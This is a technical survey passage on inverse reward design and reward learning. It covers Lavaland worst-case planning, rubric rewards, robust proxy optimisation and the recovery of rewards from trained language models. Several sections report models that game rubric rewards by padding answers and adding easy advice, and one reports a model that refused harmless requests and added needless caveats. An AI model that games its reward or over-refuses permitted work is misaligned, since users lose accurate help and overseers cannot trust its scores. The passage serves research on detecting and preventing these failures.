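The owner writes Speed. The likelihood of this is e² / (e² + e² + 1) ≈ 0.468 if the true reward is Speed or Care, and e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ + e) ≈ 0.107 if it is Quiet. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.449 for Speed, 0.449 for Care and 0.102 for Quiet. The owner therefore probably wants the robot to cross rooms, but the stated reward gives no evidence about rugs.

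The result would be different if the owner had written Speed for the room with the rug. In that room, the three proxies lead to three different routes, so an owner who cared about the rug would probably not have written Speed. The posterior for Speed would be 0.787, with the rest split equally between Care and Quiet. The learner therefore has to know which situations the author of a stated reward was thinking about in order to interpret it.

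### Two ways to approximate the constant

A real designer could write any of infinitely many reward functions, so Z(r) has too many terms to add up. Computing each term also requires solving a planning problem, because the learner has to work out what the robot would do under that proxy. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first replaces the full sum with a sum over a limited sample of proxies. The learner plans the robot's behaviour under each sampled proxy and adds up the resulting exponentials. The team found that including the candidate r itself in the sample helped.

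The second approximation compares the proxy's behaviour with all possible trajectories instead of with the behaviour of other proxies:

P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r) · [exp(r(ψ(r̃))) / Σ exp(r(ξ))]^β.

The sum runs over every trajectory ξ in the training environment. The expression in brackets is the Boltzmann probability, with a rationality coefficient of 1, that a person would demonstrate this behaviour. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing β such demonstrations. So the learner runs the robot on the proxy, treats the resulting behaviour as β human demonstrations, and applies an existing method for learning from demonstrations. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

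In the room without a rug, this means pretending that the owner once walked straight across when they could have taken the detour or stayed still. The posterior is 0.468 for Speed, 0.468 for Care and 0.063 for Quiet, which is close to the exact answer.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot could then choose the plan with the highest average reward over the posterior. In the room with the rug, the averages are 0.35 for crossing the rug, 0.90 for the detour and 0.10 for staying still, so the robot would take the detour, whereas it would have crossed the rug if it had taken Speed literally.

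But averaging doesn't always protect the robot. If the robot thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, the lava's average value is zero and the robot treats it as harmless ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used worst-case planning. The robot draws a set of reward functions from the posterior, finds each plan's lowest score across them, and chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest.

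Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour it favours, but it can change which function gives the lowest score, so the robot's designer must decide what should count as zero. The table shows each route's lowest score under Speed, Care and Quiet in the room with the rug, for three choices of zero.

| What counts as zero | Over the rug | Detour | Stay still | Robot's choice |
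|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | −1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Staying still | −2 | −1 | 0 | Stay still |
| The proxy's behaviour in training | −3 | −1 | −2 | Detour |

If staying still counts as zero reward, the robot does nothing when it is unsure enough. If the training behaviour counts as zero instead, the robot looks for a plan that is never much worse than what the designer already approved. The second worked best in the team's preliminary tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

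The team also found it safer to take the lowest score separately at each step than once for the whole trajectory. At separate steps, one sampled reward function can give lava a low score and another can do the same for some other terrain. Taking the lowest score for the whole trajectory requires a single sampled function that scores all of these terrains low, and a small sample may not contain one.

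### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a simulated grid world with four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experimenters counted how often robots entered lava, comparing those that used inverse reward design with a baseline that took the proxy literally.

In two simple versions, the robot had ready-made terrain indicators. One version had an indicator for lava, but the training maps contained no lava, so every possible weight on that indicator fitted the proxy equally well. The other had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its proxy literally could head for the lava if the proxy happened to rely on the first sensor. A robot that used inverse reward design had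 no basis for favoring either sensor, so it went to a cell that both identified as the target.

The two harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The simulated designer assigned +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, and did not account for lava. In the raw version, the proxy was a linear function of the 50 numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier version, a program first labelled each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the proxy assigned rewards to the labels.

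With either approximation, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robots in both simple versions and the raw version. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of the three familiar labels, and it had a good chance of labelling at least one cell as a target. Inference was also harder because the learner was fitting a linear function of the 50 numbers, while the training behaviour depended on the labels.

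These experiments involved no human designers, and the method has to solve planning problems during inference, which limits it to small worlds. Worst-case planning also has a drawback that better inference wouldn't remove. The team points out that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold.

### Asking the designer again

A robot that doesn't know whether something is lava or gold could ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single written reward with a series of small choices between reward functions. In the paper's example, a traveller wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her reward until her shopping assistant picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights.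 Inverse reward design can learn from her final reward only that the $7 flight was best.

The active version offers her two incomplete reward functions. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would want neither if the $7 flight were available, but her choice of the second shows that avoiding a night flight is worth the extra $2 to her. A designer who picks the best of n reward functions reveals only which one is best. Comparisons among the others let the learner recover the whole order, which is one of n! possible orders.

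The system chooses the questions it expects to give the most information, as when comparing routes in the rug example. It can also fix most of the weights and ask the designer to adjust one or two with sliders. Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question with simulated people on flight shopping and grid navigation. They asked 20 questions per run and tested the results in 100 new environments. They measured regret, which here means the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one.

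A question with many options gave the best results at first. But after as few as five answers, questions with few options led to lower regret than full inverse reward design, even when they were chosen at random. Choosing questions by how informative they would be helped further. The learner could infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, even though the questions used only weighted sums of features. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became very confident but still had high regret.

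However, questions about the training environment can't reveal the value of something that isn't in it, so Mindermann and colleagues' method would not discover Alice's view of lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by proposing new environments in which the current reward might go wrong and asking the designer to revise that reward. In simulation, this gave better rewards than keeping the original proxy, choosing environments at random or choosing the ones that seemed most difficult. One useful environment, a nearly empty road with two other cars, looked easy, but the proxy caused a crash there.

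### One reward for each environment

Designers who already have several environments usually look for one reward that works in all of them. That can be tedious, because a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The learner assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so it multiplies the likelihoods:

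P(r | r̃₁, …, r̃ₙ) ∝ P(r) · P(r̃₁ | r) · … · P(r̃ₙ | r).

For example, suppose the owner writes Speed for the room without a rug and Care for the room with one. An owner whose true reward is Care could easily have written both, so the two proxies are compatible as evidence even though they contradict each other when read literally. The posterior is 0.69 for Care, 0.25 for Speed and 0.06 for Quiet.

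In two studies, the team compared this with the usual method, which is to write a single reward. In one study, 30 people wrote rewards for five grid worlds. In the other, 60 people adjusted four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, scored 84.6% higher for ease of use and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret was lower partly because the learner treated the stated rewards as evidence of what people meant. But separate rewards still did better when the team applied the same inference to the single reward.

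In further grid-world studies, the method had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem, and with only two, both methods were easy. The method saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. People also found it easier to write a reward when many different rewards would produce the desired behaviour, but such a reward gave the learner less information and led to higher regret in other environments.

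All participants saw the desired trajectory and tried to reproduce it. This let the researchers calculate regret exactly, but it meant that participants did not have to decide what good behaviour looks like, which is a large part of a designer's usual job.

### Do people write rewards this way?

Inverse reward design assumes that designers check their rewards against the behaviour they produce, and most seem to. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed researchers who had published driving systems about how they had designed their rewards. They described the process for eight publications, and in each case they had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

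The hungry-and-thirsty experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the other half of the assumption, that such rewards may fail elsewhere. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the experts' rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. The experts had been told that the positions would vary, so a learner that trusted their rewards in every layout the experts knew about would often have been wrong.

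In the same study, 83% of the experts described a habit of scoring each state in isolation. This points to a problem for the likelihood, because a mistake shared by many designers produces systematic errors, but the Boltzmann rule treats errors as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their model.

Second, 97% of the experts added rewards for intermediate steps to help the agent learn, although the available algorithms could learn without them. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. With one such algorithm, an agent trained on an expert's discarded reward earned 138,092 points over training, while an agent trained on the same expert's submitted reward earned 1,031. A written reward can therefore reflect the algorithm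 its author was using as well as what the author wanted. To allow for this, ψ would have to describe what that algorithm learns rather than what a perfect planner would do.

### Rubrics

Many developers of language models now write rewards as rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria for judging an answer. Another language model checks each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that checking a mathematical answer against a known solution is a special case, with a single criterion of weight 1. Like the rewards in Lavaland, a rubric is a weighted sum of features, and standard rubric training optimizes it as written.

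In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways that training with a rubric can go wrong. The judge may accept an answer that doesn't meet a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something important. To measure the first, they had a panel of three stronger models check criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With a weak training judge, the share of these criteria that all three judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical tasks. With a stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

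A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Some of the damage comes from the way the criteria are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model on medical rubrics. The model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It had learned to write answers four times as long and earn points with easy advice. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

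In a weighted sum, enough minor advice can make up for a missed emergency. A physician who lists both in a rubric is unlikely to mean that. The researchers sorted the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. They also cancelled a group's credit under certain conditions, such as when the answer delayed urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, and the rubric score rose to 35.0. The trained model was still well below the original on the physicians' criteria, perhaps because credit for one group could still make up for failing another. This method replaces one fixed reading of the rubric with another, so the model again optimises a single reward.

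Other researchers leave part of the rubric open. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) treats the weights as unknown and estimates them, because equal weights let several points about tone outweigh a factual error and count the same virtue more than once when criteria overlap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the model doesn't optimise one fixed rubric throughout. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but unlike a posterior over rewards, it can't represent a criterion that the author forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training.

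### Reward code as a hypothesis

Systems that use language models to write reward functions as code usually test the code before relying on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the common procedure. A language model reads the task description, and often the simulator's source code, and proposes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy scores highest, and asks for revisions. In one run on a button-pressing task, the best of eight proposals led to 89% success and the worst to none.

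Such a system treats each reward function as a hypothesis, but only about what will train a high-scoring policy. Once the search ends, the final policy optimises the winning function literally. The search selects rewards based on behaviour in the training environment, much as inverse reward design assumes a human designer does. The winning function is therefore good evidence of what was meant in situations the simulator covers, but poor evidence for any others.

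Even there, the score may be a poor guide. The study's two raters also judged how well the robots did their tasks, and their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for assisting patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Some systems replace the score with a model's ratings of images of the robot, but images don't show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm.

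In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call generated rewards "reward hypotheses" and test them during training. Their system copies the partly trained policy, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and compares the copies on the same measure of success. Early in training the rankings were unreliable, because the policy was too weak to reach the situations where the rewards differed. On a simulated cabinet task with hand-made candidate rewards, starting with a reward for partial progress and then switching to one closer to the real goal gave a final success rate of 16%. Using the second reward throughout gave 2%. The results varied a lot between runs, and no fixed schedule was best for every set of rewards. Because the tests judge every reward by the same measure of success, they can show which reward is useful at a given stage of learning, but not whether that measure captures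 what its author meant.

### Optimising against a set of plausible rewards

Taking a reward literally may become more dangerous as systems become more capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because it takes skill to reach the extreme outcomes where the fixed and true rewards diverge. The argument covers any fixed reward that the agent constructs from the designer's message, including one produced by averaging over a posterior, so inference alone doesn't solve the problem. They propose limiting the agent's capabilities instead.

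Another approach is to optimise against many possible true rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts with a reference policy whose behaviour is acceptable. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation ρ over the situations and actions that this policy produces. Many reward functions fit that description, and the method optimises the new policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

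Let J be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. The smallest possible gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

ρ · J − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − J²).

The formula comes from splitting the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it. The first part contributes ρ · J. In the worst case, the second part penalises the very changes that the new policy makes. Suppose J is 1 and D is 2. If ρ is 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.46. If ρ is 0.4, the same policy could lower it by as much as 0.52.

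The guarantee holds only if the assumed correlation is right and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. For behavior the reference policy never shows, the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. A policy trained this way therefore avoids the unfamiliar, much as the worst-case planner does in Lavaland, and would also miss the pot of gold.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with one that optimises a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. They tested both on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and on language model training. Their method had better worst-case returns, which it was designed to maximise, and competitive true rewards. In the language model test, they also tried an ensemble, which combines several learned reward models. The ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's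 true reward and had a lower worst-case return than their method.

The hardest number to supply is ρ, because measuring it would require knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They also tested a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This rules out many implausible rewards and shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to. This version did best when the feature list was complete, but did worse when the true reward depended on a feature the designer had left out.

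## Recovering a reward from a whole policy

A demonstration is one trajectory, such as one drive to work. A policy also covers the roads the driver did not take. An observer who watches for long enough can estimate a policy by counting. If a driver reaches a junction 1,000 times and turns left 700 times, the estimated probability of a left turn is 0.7. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) separate estimating the policy from the harder problem of working out which rewards would produce it.

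Researchers have inferred rewards from whole policies in two ways. Some calculate a reward from a known policy, assuming that the person follows a version of the Boltzmann rule at every step. Others treat the policy as a single option that the person picked from all the policies they could have followed. The same behaviour can support quite different conclusions, depending on which assumption is right.

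### Inverting a policy

If a person makes one isolated choice, the Boltzmann rule is easy to invert because the logarithm of each option's probability is β times its reward, plus a constant. In a sequence of choices, an action may be likely because it is rewarding in itself or because of where it leads, so the calculation has to include future rewards.

Suppose the person maximises expected return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus at each step is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by β. The result is called an entropy-regularised policy. Let V(s) be the highest expected total of rewards and bonuses from state s onwards, and let

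Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

be the worth of taking action a in state s, where s′ is the next state. In each state the person then maximises an average plus a multiple of the entropy. This is the same kind of problem that produced the Boltzmann rule for a single choice, and it has the same kind of solution:

π(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)).

The denominator equals exp(β · V(s)), so π(a | s) = exp(β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]). Taking logarithms, dividing by β and writing out Q gives

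r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) / β + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)].

The reward is the log-probability of the action divided by β, plus the value of the current state, minus the discounted expected value of the next state.

An observer who knows β can calculate the first term but has no direct way to measure V. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not constrain V. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both.

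For example, suppose a person spends each hour in the study or the kitchen, and then stays or moves to the other room. They stay 80% of the time in the study and 50% of the time in the kitchen. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.5. The table shows the rewards for three guesses about V.

| Values assumed (study, kitchen) | Stay in study | Leave study | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
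| 2, 0 | 0.78 | 0.39 | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| 0, 2 | −0.22 | −2.61 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

In the second row, for instance, the reward for leaving the study is ln 0.2 + 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.39. All three rows produce the same behaviour, but a person with the rewards in the second row would rather start the day in the study, and one with those in the third would rather start in the kitchen. The policy supplies only two independent numbers for finding four rewards, because the probabilities in each room add up to 1, so one number per state is left free.

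The first row is the simplest choice, since the reward is then ln π / β. It describes someone who doesn't care which room comes next. Cao and colleagues show that watching the same person with a different discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can determine the rewards up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the ambiguity result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

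The formula also depends on why the person's behaviour is random. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, distinguish the entropy-regularised policy from one in which the person weighs each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a similar inversion works when some other smooth bonus replaces entropy, but the same policy then yields a different reward. The inversion fails for a person who always picks the best action apart from random slips at a fixed rate. If such a person stays in the study 80% of the time, that figure measures how often they slip, not how much they like the study.

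The rewards of rare actions are hard to infer accurately. A tenfold error in an action's probability shifts its inferred reward by 2.3/β, and telling 1% from 0.1% takes many observations. If the person never takes an action while being observed, its estimated probability is zero and its inferred reward is minus infinity.

### Optimal policies give only inequalities

Early work assumed that the observed policy was optimal, with no randomness to measure. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) writes out their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R list the rewards of the states, let P₁ hold the probabilities of moving between states when the person takes the observed action in each, and let P be the same table for some other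 action. The policy is optimal if and only if

(P₁ − P)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every other action, where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of expected returns under the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that the observed action lead, on average, to a state at least as valuable as any other action would.

Suppose a second person always goes to the study and stays there. The inequalities then require only that an hour in the study be worth at least as much as an hour in the kitchen. It could be worth slightly more, a thousand times more, or exactly the same. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, always satisfies the inequalities because it makes every policy optimal.

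Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the surviving rewards. They preferred rewards that make the observed action beat the next best by the widest margin, within a limit on the size of the rewards, and they preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. Both rules fit into a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But the rules reflect a preference for clear and simple rewards, which the observed behaviour does not support. They assign the same wide margin to a person who only slightly prefers the study as to one who can't stand the kitchen.

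An imperfect person reveals more than a perfect one. If the Boltzmann rule describes the lapses of the person who leaves the study one hour in five, the frequency of those lapses shows how close the two actions are in value.

### Choosing a policy as a whole

Under the entropy-regularised model, a person who passes the same junction every morning makes a fresh random choice each time. But real people have habits, so someone who takes the slower road on Monday will probably take it on Tuesday too.

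Laidlaw and Dragan capture this with the Boltzmann policy distribution, in which the probability of a policy is

P(π | r) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. The person makes one noisy choice of policy and then sticks to it. Past actions show which policy that was, so they help to predict later ones. In the ordinary Boltzmann model with a known reward, they don't help at all once the current state is known.

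In the rug example, suppose we know the owner has the reward Speed, but the owner sends the robot on the detour four days in a row. The ordinary model still gives a 67% chance that the owner will choose the route over the rug on the fifth day. If the owner instead picked one of three fixed habits (always over the rug, always the detour, always stay still), the owner will certainly choose the detour again on the fifth day.

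The two models also lead to different conclusions about what the owner wants when the reward is unknown. The chance of choosing the detour is 0.665 under Care and 0.245 under either Speed or Quiet. If each day is a fresh choice, the learner raises these numbers to the fourth power, and the posterior for Care is 0.965. If the owner chose a habit once, the four detours count as one piece of evidence, and the posterior for Care is 0.576.

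That second figure scores each habit by its average reward per day. Laidlaw and Dragan score a policy by its total return, which over four days makes every reward four times as large, and care then returns to 0.965. Which figure is right depends on how carefully the owner chose the habit. An owner who weighed up all four days has revealed as much as one who made four separate decisions. An owner who settled into the detour as casually as they would choose a single day's route has revealed much less. We can't tell from the detours alone which of these happened.

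### Approximating the distribution

There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector. Each value of z makes the network behave as a different policy. In a small grid world where an agent carries apples around an obstacle, one component of z came to control which way the agent went around the obstacle on the way to the tree, and another came to control which way it went on the way back.

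The method has three stages:

1. Train the network so that its policies earn high returns but also differ from one another. The variety is hard to measure directly, so a second network learns to tell these policies apart from policies drawn from a simple random distribution. The first network loses points when the second succeeds.
2. Simulate thousands of episodes, drawing a new z for each.
3. Train a sequence model on the episodes to predict the next action from the actions so far. This stands in for calculating a posterior over z, and it worked better than a direct approximation of that posterior.

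This requires the person's reward function but no human data. Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The models predicted each player's next action in three kitchen layouts. An ordinary Boltzmann model and a model of optimal play did no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games, although it had to adapt to each player within one game of under three minutes. For example, it learned to predict that a player would repeat the same inefficient move on returning to the same spot.

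The team also trained artificial partners for the game and paired them with a simulated human. Partners trained with the new model scored higher than those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model in all three layouts. Surprisingly, giving the partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, which suggests that practising with varied partners helped more than adapting to one. Laidlaw and Dragan add that policies with memory are harder to train.

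Everyone in Overcooked knows that the aim is to deliver soup, so the experiments only show that the model predicts people well when the reward is known. Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring an unknown reward to future work, but they argue that a better predictive model should help there too, because a model that can't explain behaviour under the correct reward is unlikely to find that reward. This is a good reason to distrust the ordinary Boltzmann model in such settings. But as the rug example shows, a model that allows for habits can explain the same detours under more rewards. Without some assumption about a person's habits, we can't tell a bias from a preference, however much of their behaviour we observe.

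### The reward implied by a trained language model

Anyone with a language model's weights can compute its policy, whereas a person's policy is hard to observe. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers also train many of these models on an objective close to the entropy-regularised one, so the inversion is better justified for them than for people.

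In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer starts with a reference model π_ref and trains a new policy π to earn reward without drifting too far from it. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the new policy's answers, and the weight λ sets how much the drift costs. To find the best policy, define

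π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

λ · ln Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

Training can't change the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the policy that perfect training would produce, and its reward is

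r(x, y) = λ · ln[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ · ln Z(x).

This is the earlier inversion for a single step, with λ in place of 1/β and the reference model's log-probability subtracted. An answer has a high implied reward if training made it much more likely, even if it is still rare. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it corresponds to the free value in the earlier inversion.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to skip the separate reward model. They put the log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry model in place of the reward. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

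σ(λ · ln[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − λ · ln[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

The language model can then use the ordinary cross-entropy loss to learn from human comparisons. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method worked at least as well as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

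The effect of a difference in reward depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, a reward higher by 1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An outsider who doesn't know λ can recover the order of the rewards but not their size. The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum. If the developer stopped early, the log-ratio is the reward for which the unfinished model would be optimal, which may differ from the reward used in training.

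A language model writes one token at a time, so the same calculation can be applied at every step. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the log-ratio for one token, times λ, equals that token's reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. The changes in value cancel over a whole answer, except for the value at the prompt. The policy therefore determines an answer's total reward up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that reward is divided among the tokens.

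Some researchers apply the inversion to models without preference training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 proof by Li and colleagues about a model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. If the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations, the logits are the Q values of an inverse reinforcement learning problem, and a reward follows from them. *LC-ERD* (2026) builds on the same identity to train models to reason, and interprets the result as a reward for logical consistency.

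This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the text is near-optimal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but shouldn't state it in half of its answers. If the text repeats the misconception as often as the truth, a reward read off the logits may score the two equally. The identity guarantees a reward that explains the text, but whether that reward tracks logic depends on how logical the text was.

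### Reconstructing a reward from outputs

An outside auditor may be able to prompt a model but not see its probabilities. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recovers a reward with this kind of access, using samples from both the trained model and the baseline it started from. For each prompt, the method mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the baseline (four by default). A separate network scores the answers and learns to pick out the trained model's answer.

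Before we look at the answers, each is equally likely to be the one from the trained model. If answer i came from the trained model and the rest from the baseline, the probability of the whole set is proportional to π(yᵢ | x) / π_ref(yᵢ | x), because the product of all the answers' baseline probabilities is the same for every i. By the formula for π*, that ratio is proportional to exp(r(x, yᵢ)/λ). The best possible guesser therefore follows a Boltzmann rule, and the network's scores approach the training reward divided by λ, plus a constant for each prompt.

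Beigi and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained in turn on five known reward models. They report in their introduction a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards in every case, but their detailed results are a little lower, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and ordinary correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The two rewards ranked pairs of answers the same way 84–88% of the time.

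The team tested whether the recovered reward also works for training by training the baseline again on it, with the same settings as before, and comparing the result with the model they had studied. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's answers 45.8–49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean it preferred each model equally often. Plain imitation of the studied model's answers reached only 38.5%. Direct preference optimisation, with the studied model's answers marked as preferred, reached 49.6% without building a separate reward, so the main advantage of recovering one is that people can inspect it.

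Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into a sum of simpler features and looked for those with unusually high values on answers known to exploit the original reward. In a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including padding, restatement and needless caveats. In a model that refused too much, penalising the suspect features during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. The search needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it works better for known faults than for unsuspected ones.

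In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained two small Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, and then recovered a reward from each. They searched for a reward that scored the trained model's answers above the baseline's, and doubled the penalty for pairs ranked the wrong way round. The recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Both were more accurate than the classifier that had supplied the training reward, so neither can be an exact copy of it.

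The pairs in a preliminary demonstration used the trained model's non-toxic outputs as good examples and the baseline's toxic outputs as bad ones. A learner given such pairs would find a reward for avoiding toxicity even if the training had also changed other things.

Both methods return a single reward. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, instead calculate a posterior over the weights of a linear reward, using pairs of answers from the trained model and its baseline. They use the Bradley-Terry likelihood, to which the guessing game of Beigi and colleagues reduces when there is only one baseline answer. The data arrive in rounds. If the posterior narrows between rounds, the plausible rewards are becoming more alike. If it widens, the model of the reward may be wrong. The auditor can also flag prompts on which the plausible rewards differ.

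Bou and colleagues report that retraining on the average recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as retraining on the original reward. However, their approximate posterior treats the weights as independent, which tends to make such approximations too confident. The posterior can also be narrow and still wrong if the reward is defined over the wrong features.

*rePIRL* (2026) uses recovered rewards for training instead of auditing. It learns a reward for each reasoning step from an expert model's written solutions, without access to the expert's policy or the reward that trained it. This is less direct than copying the expert, but it lets a developer combine the recovered reward with other rewards and continue training, for instance to improve on questions the expert answers badly.

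### Does the reward show what the model wants?

*From r to Q* shows that every language model, even one with random weights, is optimal for some reward over tokens. Nobody would credit a model with random weights with goals, so finding a reward that fits a model is no evidence that the model represents or pursues that reward. The mathematics therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Bou and colleagues make when they present their method as a way to verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve".

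Beigi and colleagues are more cautious, saying they need only a reward that explains how the model's behaviour changed, not the exact reward used in training. Their retraining test matches that aim. They start from the same baseline with the same settings and check whether the same behaviour comes back. A good summary of the behaviour would pass this test as easily as a true account of the model's goals.

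A recovered reward is more than a summary of the policy when it is much simpler than the policy and still predicts behaviour in new conditions. Cao and colleagues want to find the specific reward because one that merely reproduces old behaviour may fail once the environment changes. Laidlaw and Dragan add that a reward model with enough capacity becomes equivalent to imitation and loses its advantage in new situations. By this standard, a large network that scores answers to familiar prompts is mostly a summary. A short list of weights that an auditor fitted to a model's ordinary conversations would have a better claim to be more than that if it predicted what the model does when it first gets access to someone's files, and did so better than a copy of those conversations could.

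## Inferring a reward from what people say

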